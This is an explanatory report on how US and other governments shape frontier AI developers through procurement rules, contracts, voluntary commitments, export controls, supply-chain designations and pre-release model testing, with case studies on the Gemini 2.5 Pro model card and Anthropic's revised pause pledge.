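# How governments constrain AI companies without an AI statute: contracts, voluntary commitments and executive pressure

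## The tools officials have when no AI law applies

Governments can shape what artificial intelligence (AI) companies build, release and sell by passing an AI statute, a law specifically to govern AI, as the European Union did with its AI Act of 2024. Officials can also buy AI systems under contract, obtain public promises from executives, and apply older laws on exports, charities, consumer protection and government supply. In the United States, where Congress has passed no AI law of similar breadth, officials have relied heavily on these other tools. The tools most affect frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

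When no AI statute applies, most of the tools officials have rest on a general power, which is authority from a law that legislators wrote for some other purpose. An official who stops a model from going abroad relies on export-control law, and a state attorney general who sets conditions on a company's restructuring relies on charity law. Only public promises and public demands have no legal force of their own. Even then the general powers matter, because a company that receives a polite request usually knows what else the official could do.

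### What officials can do

A government is a large customer, and it can set conditions that a product must meet before any agency buys it. An agency might require a vendor to disclose how it tested a model or to keep government data out of training. In the US, the authority comes from the statutes on procurement, the process by which a government buys goods and services. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count procurement among four market mechanisms for governing AI, along with insurance, auditing and due diligence. They argue that such mechanisms have built-in enforcement because they direct where money goes, but they do not claim that markets are enough. The force of a buying condition depends on how much the company wants the sale, so it gives officials no hold over a developer that is content with its private customers.

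A negotiated contract term applies to one seller, unlike a buying condition, which applies to every seller. Agencies negotiate these terms under their ordinary power to make contracts, and the terms can constrain either party. Developers publish usage policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model, and a contract can apply those policies to the government. A ban on a specific use, such as mass surveillance of citizens, is called a use restriction. Officials who dislike such restrictions ask instead for an "any lawful use" clause (worded "all lawful purposes" in some contracts), which lets the government use the model for anything the law does not forbid.

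A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government. No law requires it, and breaking it carries no penalty in itself. Officials need no special authority to ask for one. A company that breaks its promise may still face legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, which may include false public statements about a product. The company runs little risk of this if it words the promise loosely enough.

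Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model before its public release, and the body's staff look for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) do this testing for their governments. It usually depends on the developer's consent, set out in an agreement on access and confidentiality, so the developer has a large say in what the testers see and for how long.

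Officials can also exclude a supplier by designating it a supply-chain risk. This formal finding lets an agency keep the supplier's product out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work for it. Two US statutes provide for such designations, but they differ on who must pose the risk. Under section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the national security systems of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War), the risk must come from an "adversary". Under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, it may come from "any person" who might sabotage a product, add unwanted functions to it, extract data or otherwise manipulate it. *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, on the legal-news site Mondaq, describes this difference.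 Two courts reached different conclusions on this point in 2026, when they considered the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the 2018 Act covers subcontractors as well as firms that deal directly with the agency. A developer that is designated can therefore lose business with private-sector companies too.

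Officials can bargain with a company by threatening it with exclusion or with the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president put the government's orders ahead of other customers' orders. In *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, Castro (2026) objected to reported threats of both. He argued that these powers are meant for addressing real security weaknesses and mobilising industry in emergencies, and that officials who use them to make a company accept terms it has rejected turn a purchasing disagreement into coercion.

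An export-control order bars a technology from going to foreign persons without a licence. The Commerce Department issues these orders under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company, with no public rule-making first. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country, so an order can restrict what a developer shares with its own foreign employees.

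State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the American states, enforce consumer-protection law against companies that sell to their state's residents. They also supervise charities, whose assets must serve the purpose for which donors gave them. A company controlled by a charity, as OpenAI was, cannot safely restructure over an attorney general's objection. The attorney general can agree not to object if the company accepts conditions, and can sue if it later breaks them.

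The last tool is the public demand. A minister summons a company's executives, tells them in front of the press what should change, and often adds that legislation will follow if it doesn't. The minister doesn't need to use any general legal power. Any effect comes from embarrassment and the company's guess about what the government will do next.

### How the US government buys AI, and whose terms apply

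Several of these tools depend on a purchase, and the US government can buy in more than one way. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, explains the main routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* Contractors routinely restrict how the government uses their products, she says, though much of the public argument over military AI treats such restrictions as new. Whether a contractor can impose them in a given case depends on the purchasing route, the type of contract and what the two parties negotiated.

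The most common route is commercial purchase under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most federal buying. Agencies use Part 12 to buy, on commercial terms, goods and services that already have a commercial market. The FAR's *12.212 Computer software* (2026) requires agencies to accept the licence that the vendor customarily gives the public, as long as it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The vendor does not have to grant broader rights unless it agrees to, and the government has "only those rights specified in the license" attached to the contract. The Pentagon's own purchasing rules are much the same.

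In practice, this means the agency starts with the developer's usage policy, which binds it much as it would bind a bank or a hospital. The agency has two options if it objects to a term. It can strike the term if it conflicts with federal law. For example, an agency generally cannot promise to cover a vendor's legal losses without limit, though many commercial licences include that promise. Or it can decide that a licence with a certain prohibition does not meet its needs. The rule does not then give it the rights it wants, so it has to negotiate for them, often at a price, or buy from someone else.

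Part 15 of the FAR gives agencies far more room than the commercial route to negotiate terms on use, data, transparency and audits, but it is slow, and Tillipman finds that agencies often avoid it for AI. An agency that accepts standard commercial terms to save time may end up with weak audit rights, thin data protections and no easy way to change supplier. She regards this as a more serious failing than the restrictions that companies place on the state, and it at least gets less attention.

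The FAR does not govern other transaction agreements, which Congress created for research, prototypes and some production. In 2025 the Pentagon used them for deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These agreements have few default terms, and no standard commercial licence fills the gaps. A ban on a particular use binds the government if the parties write it in, but a developer that accepts "any lawful use" gives up such restrictions. The terms therefore reflect bargaining strength more directly than under any other contracting route. Outsiders have to read the agreement itself, because they cannot infer its terms from the regulations.

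Many agencies never deal with the developer. They buy through a reseller, use a model that a cloud provider hosts, or switch on an AI feature in office software they already have. Because a contract binds only its parties, the developer's usage policy applies to the agency only if each contract in the chain passes it down. An add-on such as Microsoft Copilot falls under the terms of the existing software agreement, and an agency that wants special terms for AI has to reopen the whole deal, which few will do. Agencies can also order through the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing office. GSA negotiates a master agreement, and if that agreement includes a vendor's usage policy, an agency that places an order generally cannot override it. Orders through SEWP V, NASA's purchasing channel for computer products, must also follow the FAR's software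 provision, according to the vendor AccessAgility, which keeps a list of common licence terms that do not comply.

The more companies there are between a developer and the agency using its model, the harder it is for the developer to know what the agency is doing with the model and to object. The developer may have a contract only with the cloud provider, not with the agency. This also weakens the agency, which cannot easily demand test results or changes to the model from a company it has no contract with.

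Two standard contract clauses favor the government, whichever FAR route an agency has used. The government may normally end a contract for its own convenience, paying for work done, without showing that the vendor did anything wrong. A vendor in a dispute normally has to keep performing until the dispute is over. A developer that believes an agency has breached its usage policy may therefore have a good claim but no right to switch the model off in the meantime. An other transaction agreement can depart from both clauses, which is one reason for a developer to prefer it.

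### Legal limits in the United States

The Constitution and federal statutes restrict how officials may use these tools. The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is the limit most relevant to informal pressure. Officials may argue, criticise and make requests, but they may not use threats to make a private company suppress speech on their behalf.

The leading precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from indecent publications. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors notices on official paper that listed "objectionable" titles, thanked them in advance for cooperating and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, had received at least 35 of these notices, and a police officer usually visited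 soon after each one to ask what the firm had done. The firm stopped taking orders for the listed titles and pulled unsold copies from shops. The Court held that its compliance "was not voluntary", rejecting the state's argument that the commission had only given advice that Silverstein was free to ignore. Refusing would have broken no law, the Court reasoned, but people do not lightly disregard veiled threats from officials.

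The case matters for AI companies because an official's request can count as coercion even if the official has no power to punish and never states a threat outright. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Court applied the same reasoning to pressure through a business partner. Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, allegedly told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. Because the case was at an early stage, the Court took the allegations as true, and it held that they stated a valid First Amendment claim. The test is whether a reasonable person, viewing the conduct in context, could understand it as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. The Court considered the official's authority, the content of the communications and how the recipient reacted.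 The claim was valid even though some of the insurance was illegal and Vullo's pressure targeted business relationships rather than speech itself. By the same reasoning, an official who pressured a cloud provider to drop a developer because of the developer's public advocacy would risk violating the First Amendment.

Persuasion can still be hard to tell from coercion. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2024 that courts often have to weigh all the circumstances to find coercion. A victim who wins on the principle may also gain little. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the appeals court later granted Vullo immunity from the suit because the law had not been clear enough when she acted, according to an encyclopedia entry on the case.

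A harder obstacle is standing, the rule that a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social-media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to act against false claims about COVID-19 and elections. The Court held, six to three, that none of them had standing to seek an injunction. Each plaintiff would have had to show that a particular official pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform restricted the plaintiff's own posts on that topic, and that this was likely to happen again. The platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had begun to do so before most of the pressure. The publishers in *Bantam Books* had sued successfully over notices that went only to their distributor, but the trial court in that case had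 found that the notices stopped the sales.

Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, concludes that government pressure may in practice escape challenge unless the companies themselves sue. For AI, this limit probably matters more than the legal test for coercion. A developer that an official has threatened will usually have standing to sue, but it may not want to lose the government as a customer. If it quietly changes its model instead, a user who sues has to prove that the pressure caused the change. The company's own suit would succeed under this First Amendment doctrine only if speech was at stake. Many official demands concern security, testing or sales, and courts have not settled how far a model's outputs or a developer's training choices count as the company's speech.

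Under a related doctrine, the government may not deny someone a benefit for exercising a constitutional right, even if it had no duty to offer the benefit. In 1996 the Supreme Court extended this protection to contractors who lose government work because of what they say. The government still has wide freedom to decide what it pays for. It can decline a model whose licence forbids something it wants to do, and it can ask a supplier to work on its terms, but it cannot normally use the contract to control what the supplier says elsewhere.

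That distinction is hard to apply to a frontier developer, because the same statements may express both the company's bargaining position and its public views on safety. In the Anthropic litigation, for example, a federal court in California found retaliation for public speech, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But Mondaq reports that the appeals court in Washington attributed a parallel exclusion to the company's refusal of a contract term. Anthropic has challenged that ruling.

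The remaining limit is the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets a court set aside a federal agency's action if it is arbitrary or capricious. The agency must examine the relevant facts and explain how they support its decision. An agency that ignores an important part of the problem, or gives a reason that contradicts its own evidence, can lose in court even if it had the power to act.

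This is a useful check on formal orders but a poor one on most of the other tools. The Act generally covers final agency action, so a court may have nothing to review when an official makes a request by telephone or invites a company to sign a pledge. It does not apply to the president or to state attorneys general, and Congress has exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from it, although constitutional claims remain possible. Judges also defer more to the government on national security. Steptoe reports that in the exclusion case in Washington, the court asked only whether the Pentagon's finding was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour. Canada and Australia have different constitutions, but courts there likewise have little to set aside when a minister only makes a demand.

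### Five questions for comparing the tools

A signed pledge, a software licence and an exclusion order have little in common as legal documents, but the same five questions apply to each: whom it binds, what exactly it requires, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how easily someone can change the terms.

The parties a document constrains often differ from the ones it names. A designation against one developer changes what hundreds of contractors may install, while a usage policy may not bind an agency that bought through a reseller. The obligation itself depends on the wording. A promise to test models "appropriately" lets the company decide what is appropriate, and a ban on "mass surveillance" means little until the parties agree on what counts as mass and as surveillance. An "any lawful use" clause leaves the law as the only limit on use.

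Checking compliance requires access. A developer may be able to see forbidden uses if it runs the model on its own servers, but may not if it has handed over a copy for a classified network. An agency that wants to know whether a company tested its model properly needs either the results or the model. The consequences of a breach include bad publicity, termination of the contract, damages and a court order, but even a severe penalty may have little effect if the injured party is reluctant to invoke it.

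These tools differ most from an AI statute in how easy their terms are to change. A legislature has to vote in public to repeal a law. A company can rewrite its usage policy overnight, unless a contract fixes the version that applies, and two parties can amend a contract without telling anyone. An agency can withdraw an order as quickly as it issued it. This flexibility makes it easier to correct mistakes and keep up with models, which change faster than legislatures do. But it also lets whichever side has more bargaining power next year seek new terms. Castro makes this point about safeguards in military AI, arguing that people will treat them as negotiable if pressure over a contract can remove them.

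## The White House and Seoul commitments of 2023 and 2024

Voluntary commitments are probably the easiest of these tools for officials to obtain and for companies to abandon. The promises AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 are a good test of what such commitments achieve, because researchers have since checked them one by one. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the companies went further and promised to hold back models they could not make safe.

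### What the companies promised the White House

Seven companies signed the White House commitments on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, found it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted the most capable general-purpose models. Eight more joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024.

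The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), groups eight commitments under three duties. The duty of safety is to make sure products are safe before the public gets them. Under it, the companies promised internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm to find its weaknesses. They agreed to give significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyber attacks, a model's use of other systems, its ability to copy itself, and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

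The companies made two commitments under the duty of security. The first was to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a model. This meant limiting access to staff who needed it and running a programme to detect insider threats. The second was to reward outsiders for reporting flaws.

Four commitments come under the duty of trust. The companies would develop watermarks or similar ways to show that a model had generated a sound or image, and publish reports on the capabilities, limitations and safety evaluations of each significant new model. They would also prioritize research on societal risks and help build AI for problems such as climate change and cancer.

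These promises vary considerably in precision. A company can tell whether it has an insider-threat programme, but it will find it much harder to tell whether it has kept its promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which appears in the same sentence as promises to advance privacy and protect children. The White House called the list a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep to it until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. On a literal reading, even a weaker law on the same issues would end the promises.

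A scope clause narrowed the list further by limiting any commitment that mentioned particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of models already released. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded any new system that was only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently also narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. The clause also excluded all models then on sale. A company slightly behind the leaders could keep releasing models without having to red-team any of them under this commitment. The White House did not explain how to measure overall power, or whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of release.

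Most of the companies that joined in September were not competing to build the most powerful general-purpose model, so the July clause would have required little of them. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text, instead applied the model-specific commitments to models more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. For example, only the September wording would have covered a new Cohere model that beat the company's earlier ones but fell short of GPT-4. Neither version covered existing models or the smaller, cheaper ones that companies often release alongside their best. The September wording also gave no baseline for a company that builds no models of its own.

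The White House widened the scope but softened some of the duties. In September it asked companies to attend to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It also said that red-teaming and information sharing should be consistent with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations. A company writes its own contracts, so a confidentiality agreement with a business partner could now limit what it had to share.

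### How the companies scored

Neither text made anyone responsible for checking compliance. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, outside researchers Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the White House commitments on 30 yes-or-no questions based on phrases from those commitments. A company got a point on a question only if it had itself published enough evidence by 31 December 2024. For questions about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

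The researchers first read each company's technical reports, policies and announcements. They then ran a standard query on an AI search service for each company and question, and checked the documents it returned. Two researchers scored each item separately, citing a source and a quotation to justify the score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. The disagreements came largely from vague wording in the commitments and uneven detail in the companies' publications.

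The fourth commitment, on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, shows how the scoring worked. Wang and colleagues split it into two questions:

- Has the company set up a bounty, contest or prize that covers its flagship model, is open to outsiders, and comes with enough public information to judge it?
- Has the company extended an existing bug-bounty programme, which pays people for reporting software flaws, to its AI systems?

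Anthropic got both points. It ran an invitation-only bounty for model safety problems and later expanded it to cover universal jailbreaks, which are general methods for defeating a model's safeguards. Adobe got one point, for extending its existing programme to its image generator, Firefly. Salesforce got none because it did not specify that its bug-bounty programme covered its AI systems.

The scoring here requires more than the companies promised. They had agreed to set up new bounties *or* to include AI systems in existing ones, so Adobe arguably did everything it had promised and still scored 50%. Eight of the 16 companies earned at least one of the two points, so the average for this commitment would rise from 34% to 50% if either point were enough for full credit.

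The average score across all 30 questions was 53%, though averages for individual commitments varied widely. OpenAI scored highest with 83% (25 points), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta both scored 67%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed more than 15 months before.

| Commitment | Questions | Average score |
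|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Model-weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

The high score for watermarking is partly an artefact of the scoring. Half of the companies had no flagship model that generated sound or images, and Wang and colleagues gave each of them the full four points by default. Those points make up about an eighth of all the points the companies earned. Excluding questions that did not apply, the overall average would be about 50%. The eight companies whose flagship models did generate such content still averaged 84% on watermarking, the highest for any commitment. An industry standard for labelling content already existed,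 and six of the eight sat on the steering committee of the coalition behind it.

Companies scored lowest on model-weight security. Wang and colleagues checked whether each company had published evidence of security controls made for its weights, a programme against insider threats, and rules that limit access to staff who need it. General cloud security did not count. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three criteria, Amazon and Google each met one, and ten others met none. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The detailed results give Palantir full marks by default because it does not develop frontier models. Scoring Palantir zero instead produces an average of 17%, which would explain the difference.

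A low score on this commitment is weak evidence of poor security. The companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not on how they kept their other commitments, and a careful company may have good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three points, so some disclosure must be possible. Meta's zero is even harder to interpret, because Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models and the commitment covered weights only before release.

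The method can also score a company too generously. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a constructive step even if the company undermined it with another. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. The researchers also didn't use leaks, press reports or outside tests, so a company could earn points by describing a practice it followed badly.

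The scores cannot show whether the promises changed what companies did. Four of the signatories founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023. Its six members had the six highest scores, averaging 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Perhaps the Forum helped its members to comply, since it publishes technical guidance on commitments of this kind. But its members also had the most money and the largest safety teams, and they might have done the same work without a request from the White House. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

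Companies generally did best on the promises that served their commercial interests or matched a standard they already followed. Every company published its model's capabilities, which is also how it advertises the model. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US testing institute access to their models. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

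### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, Mistral AI of France, Samsung, and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

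The Seoul signatories affirmed nearly the same eight practices that companies had promised the White House, and added a procedure for severe risks. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI-governance documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk from a model would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. For example, a company might judge it intolerable for a model to give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon.

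The company then has to assess how close each model comes to the threshold and explain which safeguards would keep the risk below it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company may continue to develop and deploy it only if it judges that safeguards would keep the remaining risk below the threshold. If no safeguards can do so, the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is much stronger than anything in the White House text, which included a commitment to test models but didn't specify what companies should do if a model failed.

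The Seoul text also has a wider scope. It defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it covers a new model that only equals the best existing one. This closes the gap that CNAS had found in the July 2023 clause.

But the company controls each step of the procedure. It sets the threshold, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", runs the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that never wants to hold back a model can set a high threshold or judge its safeguards optimistically. The duty to publish is meant to limit this by letting outsiders read and criticise the threshold. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have published frameworks with thresholds.

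The text also gives companies leeway in two ways. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Its approach to meeting the commitments "may evolve", as long as it announces the change and gives its reasons. Two later events depended largely on how much leeway these provisions allow.

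### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. According to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, anyone could use the model for free, and Google published nothing about its safety testing. On 3 April, Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that Google had not published a safety report, usually called a model card, because it considered the release experimental.

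Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) treated the model's release without a model card as a broken promise. The White House commitments call for a report on every significant new public release within scope. Fortune thought Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly" in scope, and Google was advertising it as its most capable model yet and the leader on common benchmarks. Google did not tell Fortune whether government testing institutes had examined the model. It published a six-page model card about three weeks after the launch and said a more detailed technical report would follow.

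On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties, including former defence secretary Des Browne, took up the complaint by signing an open letter organised by PauseAI. They accused Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, of violating the Seoul commitments and wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent", as TIME reported. They also objected that Google had referred to outside testers without naming them, although UK AISI was one of them. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous checks by UK AISI and other outside testers, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

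The wording of the commitments weakens the charge that Google reported late. The Seoul signatories agreed to assess risks before deploying a model and to report publicly on its capabilities and limitations, but they set no date for the report. The White House text has no deadline either, so Google could claim that it kept its word by publishing some weeks after release. Its argument that the model was experimental is less convincing, because neither text has an exception for experiments and a model that anyone can use poses much the same risks whether or not it is called experimental.

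The parliamentarians had a stronger case about the outside testers. The companies had promised in Seoul to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders took part in assessing the risks of their models. Google explained little when it would not tell a journalist whether a government institute had tested its model and then left the institute's name out of its report. Confidentiality might excuse some of this, but it did not stop Google from naming UK AISI once the letter appeared.

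The letter had no legal consequences. The parliamentarians signed as individuals and could only ask Google to clarify its commitment. But the promise gave critics something to hold the company to. Without it, they could have complained only that Google was less open than they would like.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Unlike Google, which insisted in the Gemini dispute that it had kept its promise, Anthropic rewrote its own. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, became a model for the frameworks that other companies promised there. The policy required stricter safeguards as models became more dangerous, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

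Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), from the AI-policy newsletter Transformer, both reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic rebuilt the policy around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out its plans for safety work, and Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models.

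Anthropic reasoned that if one developer stops and the others continue, the same dangerous capabilities arrive slightly later, from companies that may be less careful. The developer that stopped also loses revenue, staff and influence over the industry. On this view, the pledge made more sense in 2023, when it was reasonable to hope that rivals or governments would adopt similar rules.

An obvious objection to the new condition is that it fails when people most need it, because companies are most tempted to cut corners in a close race, when nobody has a significant lead. If every developer adopted the same condition, each could cite the others as a reason to continue, and none would stop. Outsiders would also struggle to check the condition because they can't see how far along a rival's unreleased models are. Anthropic can fairly answer that keeping a promise it did not expect to honor would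 have been worse than revising it honestly. That is a good reason to revise the pledge openly, but it also suggests that the original gave the public less assurance than it seemed to.

Whether the change breaks the Seoul commitments depends on how one reads them. The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind, so a developer that went ahead in that situation would seem to be in breach. But the clause that lets approaches evolve covers all the numbered paragraphs, including this promise, and requires only a public explanation, which Anthropic gave. If that is enough, a company can remove the most important duty in the document by publishing its reasons. No government has to approve the change under either reading.

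### The case for and against such promises

Defenders of voluntary commitments usually cite their speed first. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, several people called the 2023 promises a good first step because they were quicker and more flexible than legislation and gave policymakers prototypes of possible rules. Wang and colleagues add that companies can try different ways of meeting a voluntary commitment and follow one set of practices across countries with different legal systems. A company can also sign without fearing that an early mistake will lead to a lawsuit, which may make it willing to promise more.

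There is some evidence that the promises spread. The practices on the White House list reappeared in Seoul ten months later, with signatories from Asia, Europe and the Middle East, and some have since become law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it, which removes the gap in timing that Google relied on. But California adopted the duties to disclose without the duty to stop if a risk is too high, and a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification.

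The main argument against voluntary commitments is that companies get credit for making them whether or not they keep them. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, or do part of what it promised in a way that nobody can check. Wang and colleagues warn that the public may meanwhile believe the company has taken significant action. They propose wording commitments more precisely and stating what evidence would show that a company had kept each one. They would also write different commitments for different kinds of company, so that officials do not ask a firm without a model to protect model weights. They suggest that signatories report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they have done and what they changed because of the commitments. Anthropic already keeps a public page that matches its actions to its commitments, though a company's account of its own record has obvious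 limits.

Older industries offer better evidence on whether promises change conduct, because regulators have measured the results for longer. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry set up Responsible Care, a voluntary code on safety and pollution. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) compared roughly 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001, adjusting for the possibility that firms under more regulatory pressure were more likely to join. Plants whose owners took part emitted 15.9% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants whose owners did not, while pollution across the sample fell by about 4% a year.

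The same two economists found in a separate study that Responsible Care members had fewer accidents. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an accident destroys a firm's own equipment and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. If the same holds for AI, companies are likely to keep promises about theft of their models better than promises about harm to the public. The comparison is loose because pollution is far easier to measure than the risk from a model. But Responsible Care in those years, like the White House and the Seoul signatories, did not require outside certification.

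## Government testing of models before release

The companies that made the White House and Seoul commitments promised to test their models, but did not promise to let any government examine a model before release. CAISI and UK AISI get that access through separate agreements with individual developers.

### How the two institutes gained access

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first US agreements on government testing of AI models in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, was to receive major new models from both companies before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and left out the other frontier developers.

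The Biden administration created the institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the new name as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". The core work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Staff still test whether frontier models could help with cyber attacks or biological and chemical weapons.

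On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part, but its list of five omits Meta. CAISI described the new terms only in outline, so what the renegotiation changed is unclear.

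CAISI's position is fairly weak. No statute establishes it, and bills to do so have not passed. Its leadership also depends on the White House. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lost the director's job four days after starting. The Washington Post reported that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him.

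The British government founded its institute, UK AISI, in 2023 and has signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These cover research on AI security as well as unrelated aims, such as using AI in public services. The memoranda record what both sides intend, but neither side can enforce them in court. When Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026, it announced a similar agreement with UK AISI, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

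### What happens in a test

A test begins when the developer gives the institute access to an unreleased model. CAISI reports that developers frequently provide a version with reduced or removed safeguards. This helps because a finished model will refuse many dangerous requests, and refusals reveal little about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Testers can also attack the version with its safeguards in place to see how much effort it takes to defeat them.

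CAISI has not announced a minimum testing period, and the time available is often short for the work required. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who noted that developers once released six models within three months. Frazier and Rozenshtein doubt that CAISI has enough staff and money to examine every model that might be waiting at once.

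The tests concentrate on dangers to national security, so officials learn little from them about whether a model discriminates or gives bad medical advice. In a cyber test, staff typically give the model software tools and a target on a closed network, then record how far it gets. Biological tests have to be less direct, because nobody can safely let a user make a pathogen to check the model's instructions. Testers rely more on asking the model questions and having experts judge the answers.

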